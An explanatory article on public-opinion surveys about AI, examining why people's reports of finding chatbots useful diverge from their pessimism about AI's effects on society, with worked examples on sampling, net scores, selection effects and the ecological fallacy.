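# Why firsthand use and abstract attitudes toward AI diverge in surveys

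## What the surveys measure and where the divergence appears

Pollsters ask people about the artificial intelligence (AI) tools they use themselves, usually chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about AI as a whole. The answers often diverge. Many people say that the tools help them but that AI will harm society. How wide the divergence looks depends a good deal on which answers one compares.

A bookkeeper who drafts client letters with a chatbot might tell a pollster that it helps her work a lot, and a minute later say that AI's effect on society over the next 20 years will be somewhat negative. Both answers may be sincere and true. The chatbot saves her an hour a day, and she expects that firms will soon hire fewer junior bookkeepers.

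Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes interviews that the polling company Gallup held with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025 to test draft questions for a worldwide survey. One South African participant called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and said of AI, "This thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was "not so worried for myself" but worried about people early in their careers. These interviews show that one person can sincerely hold such mixed views, but 48 are too few to show how common the mixture is.

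Poll percentages give only a rough idea of how many people find AI helpful but also expect it to harm society. If 60% of chatbot users say the chatbot helps them and 50% of the same users expect AI to harm society, the share who said both could be anything from 10% to 50%. Finding the exact share requires counting the individual users who gave both answers.

### Three comparisons

A firsthand report is an answer about AI tools that the respondent has used. For example, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports answers from a February 2026 survey on whether using AI chatbots helps or hurts "how productive you are". A general attitude is an answer about AI as a whole, such as whether its growing use in daily life makes the respondent more concerned or more excited. When people say that the public likes the tools and fears the technology, most are comparing firsthand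 reports with general attitudes.

Only users can give a firsthand report, so Pew asked only chatbot users about productivity, but asked all respondents about AI in general. Part of any difference in the answers may therefore reflect differences between chatbot users and the public as a whole. The headline number also depends on which group is counted. Among chatbot users, 61% said that chatbots help their productivity. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), gives the figure as three in ten of all adults.

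The self–society gap is the difference between the effect people expect AI to have on themselves and the effect they expect it to have on society. Pew asked, in matching words, whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be positive or negative, and whether its impact "on you, personally" will be positive or negative. Both answers are forecasts that people can make without ever having used a chatbot, so the gap is not evidence about firsthand use, although writers often cite it as if it were.

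The user–non-user gap is a difference between groups of people who answer the same question. It is separate from the differences within one person's answers, such as when she likes her chatbot more than AI in general or expects better for herself than for the country. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how often they had used AI in the past month and whether its impact on the United States over the next 10 years would be positive or negative. The center then compared the forecasts of three groups: people who never used AI in that month, people who used it once or twice or a few times, and people who used it many times or almost every day.

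Whether someone counts as an AI user in a survey depends partly on what they consider AI. Gallup's interviewees generally took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Someone who reads an AI summary above every search result may honestly report never using AI.

Journalists conflate these comparisons with each other and with others that look similar. The headline of Sheera (2026), *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*, is based on Pew's finding that young Americans use AI more than older ones and are also more pessimistic about it. That difference between age groups is weak evidence about whether users dislike AI more than non-users do. Suppose 80% of the young and 30% of the old use AI. Among the young, 50% of users and 70% of non-users dislike it; among the old, 30% of users and 40% of non-users do. Then 54% of the young dislike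 AI, compared with 37% of the old, even though users in both age groups dislike it less often than non-users.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, but this doesn't show whether the daily users are the fearful ones. Comparisons over time have the problem too. Wilkins (2026) implied causation in the headline *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, but the article's summary describes familiarity with AI as "coinciding with" a rise in negative feeling, and the two trends may be unrelated.

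### Four ways in which questions differ

Survey questions about AI differ in their object (a named tool or "AI" in general), time frame (today or 20 years from now, for example), scope (from the respondent to the whole country) and the kind of judgment they call for. The bookkeeper might find her chatbot useful but not trust its arithmetic, feel uneasy about it and want the government to regulate it. The table sorts some real questions, in shortened wording, by these four features.

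| Question | Object | Time | Scope | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots help or hurt how productive you are? (Pew Research Center) | Chatbots | Now | Me | Usefulness |
| Will AI's impact on you be positive or negative? (Pew Research Center) | AI | Next 20 years | Me | Overall effect |
| Will AI's impact on society be positive or negative? (Pew Research Center) | AI | Next 20 years | Society | Overall effect |
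| Are you confident that US companies will use AI responsibly? (Pew Research Center) | Companies that make or use AI | Unstated | Country | Trust |
| Does AI make you more hopeful or more worried? (Lau and Nugroho, a draft) | AI | Future | Unstated | Emotion |
| Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | AI | Up to now | Country | Policy |
| Would you support new data centers in your area? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Data centers | Unstated | My area | Policy |

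Pew's two impact questions differ only in whether they refer to "you" or "society". Both cover AI's impact over the same 20 years and have the same answer options, so a difference between the answers has something to do with that difference in scope. Question order may also have affected the answers, because respondents may all have judged society first and themselves second. Pew's published document notes a random order for some other pairs of questions but not for this one.

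The productivity question differs from the society question in all four features at once. If people answer more positively about productivity, the cause could be the word "chatbots", the present tense, the word "you", the narrowness of productivity as a topic, or some mixture, and the two percentages alone can't show which. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer to the society question but not to the productivity question. To find out which feature matters, a pollster would have to ask intermediate questions that change one feature at a time, such as whether chatbots help or hurt the country's productivity, and then whether they will do so in 20 years.

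Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed research on why people's attitudes so often failed to match their behaviour. They found strong matches only where researchers had measured both toward the same target and with respect to the same action. Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa (2025), in *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, a review of how question wording varies, give the example that "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" predicts who registers far better than "I support organ donation". The theory concerns attitudes and behaviour, so it applies to pairs of survey answers only by analogy. But it does suggest that broad opinions and particular habits ordinarily match only loosely, and that people who use AI daily and disapprove of it do not always need a special explanation.

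### Samples, margins of error and net scores

Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, define a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In the United States, a pollster typically draws home addresses at random from a postal list and invites the residents by letter to join a panel that answers surveys online. The pollster knows each address's chance of selection but not the chance that someone who opens the letter will agree to join, and many people refuse. As Druckman and colleagues explain, refusals bias a result only if the people who refuse differ from those who join on what the survey measures. In surveys about AI they might, since people who dislike digital technology may well dislike online surveys.

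An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, whom companies recruit through online advertisements, reward sites and the like. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test of three samples of each type, about 5,000 people apiece, against 28 facts known from official sources, such as voter turnout. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error appeared to come from respondents who say yes to almost anything, and such people will presumably say yes to using AI as well. (The test covers facts. No official record exists of how worried Americans are about AI, so nobody can run the same check on attitudes.)

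Opt-in polls can produce large errors. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded them from a comparison of AI surveys, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

AI has since made this problem worse. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran a survey with hidden checks for AI agents on seven online platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed may be humans who pasted in text. But the respondents who failed rated using AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than the others did, so their answers can distort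 a study of attitudes toward AI.

Opt-in samples are still useful. Druckman and colleagues note that experiments on volunteers often find an effect in the same direction as experiments on probability samples. But volunteers are a poorer guide to what share of the public holds a view, or to how strongly two answers are correlated. The user–non-user gap is a correlation of this kind, between whether people use AI and what they think of it.

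The margin of error says how far a percentage from a probability sample is likely to stray from the figure for the whole population through the luck of the draw. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the example of a poll with a margin of 3 points in which 58% approve of a governor: the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. "Probably" usually means 95 times in 100. For a percentage near 50 the calculation is

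margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) × √d

where n is the number of respondents and d, the design effect, allows for the precision a pollster loses through the sampling method and through weighting (counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population). Annenberg's 1,320 respondents and design effect of 1.67 give about 3.5 points.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Annenberg's summer 2026 sample contained 253 non-users and 483 heavy users. If the same design effect holds within each group, the margins are about 8 and 6 points, and the margin on the difference between the groups is about 10. A 7-point gap between users and non-users in a survey of that size could therefore easily be due to chance. AAPOR adds that the margin covers only sampling error, not the effects of badly worded questions, and does not apply to opt-in polls at all. *Opt-in Online Research*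 (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR as calling a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading".

A net score is the percentage who give a positive answer minus the percentage who give a negative one. In Annenberg's spring survey, 56.6% expected AI to be good for medical research and 15.8% expected it to be bad, a net score of +40.8. (The columns headed "NET" in the center's main tables instead show the sum of the "very" and "somewhat" answers.) Net scores make it easy to compare questions, but they hide how many people are in the middle. A score of zero may mean that 45% are for and 45% against, or that 5% are for, 5% against and the rest unsure. Net scores also have wider margins of error than the percentages behind them. If a question allows only two answers, the margin doubles, because each person who changes sides lowers one percentage and raises the other.

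### Why a correlation between use and approval does not show cause

If a large, well-run survey finds that people who use AI approve of it more, using it may have won them over, or the approval may have come first. The first explanation is psychologically plausible because people weigh risks differently when they learn about them by trying than when they read the odds, which researchers call the description–experience gap. The second is called selection, and some non-users describe it themselves. When Pew asked Americans who do not use chatbots why not, the most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60%, while 54% cited concern about their personal information and 45% cited distrust in the chatbots' accuracy. People's accounts of their own motives are not always reliable, but these respondents describe their attitudes as the reason they don't use chatbots.

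Selection also occurs when people stop using AI. Annenberg counts anyone who reports no use in the past month as a non-user, so a person who tried a chatbot in March, hated it and gave up is a non-user by June. Because disappointed users leave the group while satisfied ones stay, users would look more favourable towards AI than non-users even if trying it changed nobody's mind.

Some other factor may also drive both AI use and favorable attitudes toward it. A programmer may use AI because an employer pays for it and think well of it because programmers tend to like new software. Pollsters can partly account for this by comparing users and non-users of the same age, education and occupation, but they can't adjust for traits they never measured, such as a fondness for gadgets. To separate the effect of use from selection, researchers have to assign the tool at random. If they can't, they can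 survey the same people before and after they start using it, which shows whether the attitude or the use came first, but not whether something else changed in between.

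## Polls that ask about the respondent's own life and about society

In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults about the chatbots they use, about AI's effect on their own lives and about its effect on society. The same survey therefore contains both firsthand reports and a gap between what people expect for themselves and what they expect for society. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults use chatbots, about half of them daily. Of all adults, 30% said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Looking 20 years ahead, 23% expected AI's effect on them personally to be positive and 31% expected it to be negative, while 16% expected its effect on society to be positive and 40% expected it to be negative.

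As net scores, these results are +25 for productivity, −8 for oneself and −24 for society. The score falls 33 points between help today and one's own future, and another 16 between one's own future and society's. Only the second gap compares like with like, because the first compares a current benefit with a forecast. Americans on balance expect AI to be bad for them personally and worse for society, so "good for me, bad for society" is a poor summary of their forecasts.

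### From chatbots today to one's own future

The productivity question and the personal forecast differ in subject ("AI" makes some people think of robots and science fiction), time frame and the judgment they require. Only chatbot users answered the productivity question, so the 30% and the 5% exclude the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots.

Among users alone, the two figures are 61% and 9%, according to Gottfried and colleagues' table. This makes the net score among users about +52, and the first drop becomes about 60 points instead of 33. Neither drop is a fair measure, because non-users also contributed to the −8. Pew's tables split the forecasts by age, income and party but not by chatbot use.

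Productivity is also the most favourable of the five effects that Pew asked users about:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps | Hurts | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 9% | 29% | +52 |
| How informed you are | 58% | 10% | 32% | +48 |
| How creative you are | 43% | 22% | 35% | +21 |
| How happy you are | 16% | 9% | 74% | +7 |
| Your relationships with other people | 13% | 15% | 72% | −2 |

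If Pew had asked only about relationships, the series of figures would have started at −1 among all adults, and the gap between the first two would have almost disappeared. Someone forecasting AI's overall effect on her life may well care more about her happiness and relationships than about her output, and most users report that AI has had no effect on either of the first two. Only 36% of users said they enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% said not too much or not at all.

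The polling company YouGov got an even less favorable answer when it asked Americans in August 2025 to imagine losing their AI tools. Asked about daily activities outside work, 13% said they would become harder, 18% said easier and 51% saw no difference. Workers gave similar answers about their jobs, with 15% saying harder and 18% easier. A third of the sample never used AI for personal reasons, which accounts for many of the "no difference" replies. The "easier" replies are harder to explain. Some respondents may have had in mind AI features they would like to switch off, and some may have misread a question about not having something. Either way, the claim that people find AI tools helpful depends heavily on questions about productivity and information.

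### From oneself to society

The second step is much easier to interpret because Pew's two forecast questions differ only in scope. Pew showed each respondent the answer options in the same order both times. Sampling error can't explain the 16-point difference in net scores, because the margin of error on that difference is under 5 points even on the least favourable assumption about how the two answers are related.

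Of the 16 points, 7 come from more positive answers about oneself and 9 from fewer negative ones. Nearly all of those 9 points come from the "very negative" answer, which 20% chose for AI's effect on society but only 12% for its effect on themselves. The shares choosing "somewhat negative" were almost equal, at 20% and 19%. The share who were not sure was 13% for society and 19% for oneself, so part of the gap comes from people being unsure how AI will affect them rather than expecting to be fine.

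The gap could appear even if only about 13% of respondents answered the two questions differently. The true share is probably higher, since some people's answers must have differed in the opposite direction, but most Americans could still see their own future and the country's similarly.

Pew's respondents are also a random sample of the society they were judging, so their personal forecasts together amount to a forecast for American adults, with a net score of −8. If the −24 they gave society is nearer the truth, then many respondents are too hopeful about themselves, or they count things under "society" that hardly affect their own lives, such as how elections are run or the prospects of other people's children. A net score also doesn't measure the size of each effect, so a respondent who expects a minority to suffer badly could reasonably rate society lower than most people rate their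 own lives.

The size of the gap barely changes from group to group, although the level of optimism varies a lot. Men's net scores were +2 for themselves and −14 for society, and women's were −16 and −32, a gap of 16 points for both. Republicans had a gap of 14 points and Democrats one of 17. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group with positive scores on both questions (+21 and +6), and their gap was 15 points. The reason women are more pessimistic than men about AI therefore seems to be different from the reason people are more pessimistic about society than about themselves.

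Income is a partial exception. Upper-income adults gave +10 for themselves and −10 for society, while lower-income adults gave −15 and −26. Upper-income adults come closest to the popular picture of people who expect to do well out of AI while their country does badly.

### Jobs

The contrast is most striking in polls about work. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers polls from August 2025 (14–16 August in the United States) in Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Depending on the country, 45–66% of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and 6–14% expected the reverse. But only 16–27% of workers were worried about AI's impact on their current job.

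These answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, everyone who had predicted a net loss would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who had expected to keep their jobs. Respondents are also making a prediction when they answer about society but reporting a feeling when they answer about their own jobs. A worker who puts her chance of losing her job at 15% might or might not say she is worried.

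Worry also depends on the time frame. When YouGov asked people who had not retired about their future careers, worry rose to 33–36% in the English-speaking countries and 21–28% in the others. In the United States, 22% were worried about their current job and 35% about their future career, while 62% expected net job losses. Asking about future careers therefore narrows the original 40-point difference by about a third, though that question also went to people without jobs. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the worried outnumbered the unworried by 10 points.

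In Italy and Spain, people viewed AI's effect on jobs up to 2025 more favorably than its future effect. When YouGov asked what impact AI had had so far on job security, net scores were slightly positive in Italy (+6) and Spain (+10), against −56 in Britain. Yet the most common forecast in both Italy and Spain was that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates.

Quinnipiac University polled Americans about jobs, daily life and education in two successive years, using probability samples reached by dialling random telephone numbers. The table compares *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted on 3–7 April 2025, with *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted on 19–23 March 2026.

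| Question | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good / more harm in your day-to-day life | 38% / 44% (−6) | 34% / 55% (−21) |
| AI will do more good / more harm in education | 32% / 54% (−22) | 27% / 64% (−37) |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make your own job obsolete (workers) | 21% | 30% |

Personal worry about jobs grew by 9 points in a year, and the expectation of fewer job opportunities overall grew by 14. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, called the 2025 contrast the "Workforce Paradox". The contrast remains when only workers are considered. In 2026, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of surveys, also found more worry about overall employment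 than about people's own livelihoods. The pattern is well established, but "paradox" is too strong unless workers' estimates of their own risk add up to far fewer lost jobs than they predict for the country. None of these polls asked for such estimates.

### Topic can matter more than scope

In both years Quinnipiac's respondents were 16 points more negative about education than about their daily lives. This equals Pew's gap but measures something different, because Quinnipiac's two questions differ in topic as well as scope. On other topics, people can be more hopeful about a public matter than about a private one. In 2026, 43% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in health care and 45% expected the opposite, a net score of −2, compared with −21 for their own daily lives. In 2025, when Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances" instead, the net score was +35, compared with −6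 for daily life.

YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked about AI's impact so far. In the American results, 41% saw a positive effect on the ease and convenience of daily life activities and 24% a negative one (net +17), while 24% saw a positive effect on American society in general and 44% a negative one (net −20). Americans apparently think that AI makes life more convenient for people in general but has been bad for the country. YouGov did not ask about the respondent's own convenience, so these results do not measure a gap between self and society.

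### Where the gap is small or absent

*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom conducted in April 2026, found almost no self–society gap on general questions. It found that 27% agreed that AI will improve their life, 28% that it is positive for the UK and 24% that it is positive for humanity. Subtracting those who disagreed gives net scores of −11 for one's own life, −4 for the country and −15 for humanity, so respondents were slightly more negative about AI's effect on their own lives than on the UK. The wording probably contributed to this difference, because "improve my life" is a more demanding statement than "positive for the UK". A retired person, for example, could easily think AI is good for the country without expecting it to improve their own life.

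More specific questions in the same study did produce large gaps. According to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 60% thought that AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. Similarly, 57% of the public expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates, but 55% of workers were not worried about AI replacing them. The answers about thinking are harder to reconcile than those about jobs, because they concern harm that respondents believe has already happened. If the 60% are right about other people, some of those who see no harm in themselves may be mistaken, though respondents could answer yes about others if only some of the people they know were affected.

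Pew's earlier figures show no clear gap either between what the public expected for themselves and for the country. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2024, 24% of US adults thought AI more likely to benefit than harm them and 43% thought the reverse, a net score of −19. 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, and the television station KIRO 7 reported that about twice as many expected a negative one, a net score of roughly −17.

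Pew changed the answer options for its personal question between 2024 and 2026, so the two surveys can't establish that the gap opened in that period. The 2024 question offered "benefit", "harm" and "not sure", with no middle option. In 2026 Pew added "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose. The positive share hardly moved (24% and then 23%), while the negative share fell from 43% to 31%. Most likely, many people who had picked "harm" because there was no middle option chose the new one. The 2024 question about the country already had a middle option, so that year's two questions did not offer equivalent choices.

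Despite the unmatched wording, a gap did appear among AI experts. McClain and colleagues also surveyed 1,013 of them, mostly people who had published or spoken at AI conferences. Of these, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 56% expected it to have a positive effect on the country.

### Younger and older adults

In Pew's February 2026 survey, young people used AI the most and were the most pessimistic about how it would affect both themselves and society. The same age pattern is behind Sheera's headline.

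| Age | Use chatbots | Net score, oneself | Net score, society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | −17 | −34 | 17 |
| 30–49 | 61% | −4 | −22 | 18 |
| 50–64 | 42% | −4 | −20 | 16 |
| 65 and over | 23% | −11 | −20 | 9 |

The gap between the harm people expect AI to do to society and the harm they expect it to do to them is no larger among young adults than among middle-aged people. It is smallest among people aged 65 and over, though 29% of them were not sure how AI would affect them, compared with 12% of those under 30.

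That uncertainty also exaggerates the age difference. Among people who gave an opinion about their own future, 43% of the under-30s and 41% of the over-65s expected a negative effect, compared with 37% and 35% of the two groups in between. More of the difference remains in views about society, where 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect.

Young adults' firsthand reports are also mixed. Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age on productivity. Among adults under 30, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, which works out to roughly 38% and 30% of chatbot users in that age group. Among users of all ages, the shares were 43% and 22%. Some of young adults' pessimism may therefore be consistent with their experience.

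In Quinnipiac's polls, the generations are closer together on daily life. In March 2026, 55% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, the same share as the public as a whole and slightly below the 58% of baby boomers. A year earlier, 47% of Generation Z expected more good than harm and 42% expected more harm than good. The samples of each generation are small, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

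On jobs, though, Generation Z was more pessimistic than baby boomers about society but less worried about themselves. 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, against 66% of baby boomers, yet only 26% of Generation Z workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, against 35% of baby boomer workers. Young people in a first job may not expect or want to keep it for long, so a question about that job may not capture their main worry about work. YouGov's results for young respondents are consistent with this explanation. In the English-speaking countries, 40–49% of them were worried about their future careers, while across all nine countries only 18–31% were worried about their current jobs.

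Whether young adults are the most negative age group also depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports another survey, from June 2026, in which 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The younger group was also more likely to be mainly excited, at 11% against 4%. But the younger group was more negative about jobs, with 73% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, compared with 63% of the oldest group.

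## Polls that compare users with non-users

When pollsters compare AI users with non-users directly, users are usually more favourable, even though young Americans use AI more than older ones and expect worse from it. The size of the gap depends heavily on the topic, and even the heaviest users are often not positive on balance.

In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults what impact AI would have on the country over the next 10 years. Light users in the table had used AI at most a few times in the past month, and heavy users had used it more often.

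| Group | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 9% | 22% | 54% | 15% | −45 |
| Light users | 14% | 39% | 40% | 7% | −26 |
| Heavy users | 29% | 37% | 29% | 5% | 0 |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact, far more than chance would produce. But heavy users were evenly split between optimists and pessimists. The margin of error on their net score is about 9 points, so they could lean slightly either way. In the center's spring survey, they leaned negative, by 34% to 23%. Non-users also held stronger views, with 34% expecting a "very negative" impact, compared with 13% of heavy users.

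The difference between light users and non-users is less certain. In the spring, 47% of light users and 46% of non-users expected a negative impact, but 23% of non-users weren't sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 51% of light users and 60% of non-users did.

Neither age nor party explains the gap. Americans aged 65 and over are the most likely to be non-users (34%) and the least likely to expect a negative impact (30%), so age alone would make non-users slightly less negative than heavy users. Democrats are somewhat more negative than Republicans, but the two parties have nearly the same share of non-users (20% and 19%). Annenberg's tables don't cover education, income or occupation, any of which might account for part of the gap.

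### Where use matters and where it does not

The center also asked about 13 specific areas, six in the summer and seven in the spring. The table gives net scores, and the last column shows how much higher heavy users scored than non-users.

| Expected impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research (spring) | +4 | +35 | +62 | 58 |
| Education and skills | −35 | −19 | +13 | 48 |
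| Government services (spring) | −28 | −16 | +12 | 40 |
| The economy (spring) | −36 | −24 | −6 | 30 |
| The environment | −46 | −33 | −25 | 21 |
| Accuracy of online news | −50 | −40 | −30 | 20 |
| Mental health (spring) | −38 | −36 | −22 | 16 |
| Children's safety online | −57 | −53 | −42 | 15 |
| The creative arts (spring) | −24 | −28 | −12 | 12 |
| Jobs | −51 | −49 | −41 | 10 |
| Household utility costs (spring) | −26 | −27 | −20 | 6 |
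| Privacy and data security | −62 | −63 | −62 | 0 |
| Competition with China (spring) | −32 | −39 | −38 | −6 |

The margin of error on these differences is roughly 15 points, so the last five rows are compatible with no difference. On privacy, 68% of non-users and 69% of both light and heavy users expected a negative impact. On jobs, 58% of non-users, 59% of light users and 57% of heavy users did. But heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect a very negative impact on jobs (26% compared with 41%).

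Worry about one's own job also doesn't vary clearly with AI use. In the spring, Annenberg asked people how worried they were about losing work or hours to AI. Among those with jobs, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried, and these differences are within the margin of error.

Good experiences with AI could explain why heavy users in the table are more positive about its use in education, since many of them have presumably had a chatbot explain something to them. Such experiences are a poor explanation for the gap on medical research, which is the widest, because very few chatbot users have any firsthand knowledge of that field. Non-users were often unsure about medical research, but even among people with an opinion, 76% of heavy users were positive, against 40% of non-users. Users may be extending a good impression of AI from familiar tasks to unfamiliar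 ones. Or people who expect a lot from science in general may be quicker to take up AI, in which case their optimism about medicine came first.

The results at the bottom of the table are easier to understand. Whether AI harms privacy or jobs depends largely on what companies and governments do with it. A worker whose chatbot drafts excellent letters doesn't learn from using it what her employer will do next year or who will end up with her data.

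An earlier US poll, Gallup (2025), defined frequent users as people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week. They were more positive than other people about AI in medical diagnosis and treatment (63%) but more negative about its effect on the spread of misinformation (75%). In Annenberg's survey, by contrast, heavy users were somewhat less negative than non-users about the accuracy of online news. The two polls define use so differently that they may not be describing the same people, since someone can use five AI-enabled products without ever opening a chatbot.

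### Trust in the information AI provides

The gap between users and non-users is widest on trust. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 US adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it personally.

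Gallup asked a similar question in 2026 as part of a 37-country study with Microsoft, which sells AI tools. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, gives the American results by frequency of use.

| Use of AI | Some or a lot of trust (NORC) | Complete or considerable trust (Gallup, in Antipov) |
|---|---|---|
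| Daily | 80% | 45% |
| Weekly | 73% | 26% |
| Less often | 56% | 15% |
| Never | 20% | 8% |

Both columns fall steadily. Their levels differ mainly because NORC's figures include people with "some" trust as well as those with "a lot", who made up just 5% of its whole sample.

These gaps arise partly because daily users are giving something close to a firsthand report on AI answers they have read and sometimes checked, while people who have never used AI can only give a general attitude based on what others have told them.

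Education also plays a part, but a limited one. In NORC's survey, 61% of people with a bachelor's degree trusted AI's information, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. Even if every daily user had a degree and everyone who never uses AI had a high school education or less, that 20-point difference would account for only a third of the 60-point gap.

In December 2025, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults about AI chatbots for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (chatbots will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 19 points higher than everyone else, after adjustment for age, gender, education and political orientation. Men scored 7 points higher than other respondents, and education made no difference.

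Weekly users also had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting a chatbot's information, depending on the topic. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If 45% of the other respondents trust chatbots on some topic, their odds are 45 to 55. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives a share of about 74% among weekly users, which is much higher but well short of double.

Of the whole British sample, 77% were enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70% were worried about their risks, so at least 47% were both. Enock and Margetts report the differences between weekly users and the rest as odds ratios. Ignoring the adjustments for age and other factors, these imply that roughly 89% of weekly users were enthusiastic and 63% were worried, compared with roughly 53% and 83% of the others. Weekly use is therefore more strongly linked to enthusiasm than to lack of worry.

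The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for pay, and were unusually familiar with AI. About 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Most of the comparison group had therefore tried chatbots but didn't use them every week. The survey is better evidence about frequent and infrequent users than about people who have never used a chatbot.

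### Individuals and countries

Gallup's international study is the largest comparison of this kind. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026 (Begeek, *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026). In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) summarised the results as more optimism than concern overall, with high levels of worry in Western countries. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in all of the 37 countries except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reports that majorities of people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but to benefit their country in only 18.

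Within countries, daily users tended to worry less. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. In Canada the figures were 54%, 72% and 69%.

The pattern looks different when countries are compared. Worry was most common in the United States (74%), the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). Antipov reports that an average of 29% of people used AI daily in the study's seven rich Western countries, against 17% in the other 30. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

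There is nothing contradictory about it. Suppose that two countries have equal populations and that daily users worry less than other people in both:

| | Use AI daily | Daily users who worry | Others who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 38% |

Country A has five times as many daily users and nearly twice as much worry, even though daily users in each country are 20 points less likely to be worried than everyone else there. Something else about A makes both groups more worried. Pooling the two populations would hide the relationship almost completely, because 53% of daily users and 54% of everyone else would be worried.

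Using differences between countries to infer differences between individuals is known as the ecological fallacy. If daily use does reduce worry, cutting it to 10% in A would raise worry there from 70% to 78%, but someone who looked only at the last column might expect worry to fall.

The actual American figures are consistent with this. Among Americans who use AI daily, 68% are worried, slightly more than the 67% of the Dutch public, the second most worried in the study. So if every American used AI daily and felt as today's daily users do, the United States would still rank near the top for worry.

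High use doesn't go with high worry everywhere, either. Singapore had the largest share of daily users, at 46%, and 77% of Singaporeans aware of AI thought it would help their country, Begeek reports. In China, 35% used it daily and a majority expected it to help the country. Gault reports that positive feelings generally rose with a country's level of adoption, with the United States as an exception. (He also gives 43% as the median share of daily users. That must be the share who have ever used AI, as Antipov has it, since daily use averaged only 17% in 30 of the countries.)

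Comparisons between rich and poor countries need particular care because Gallup's figures on feelings about AI cover only people who had heard of it. Those people made up 96% of adults in Singapore but 12% in Malawi, where they are unlikely to be typical of the population.

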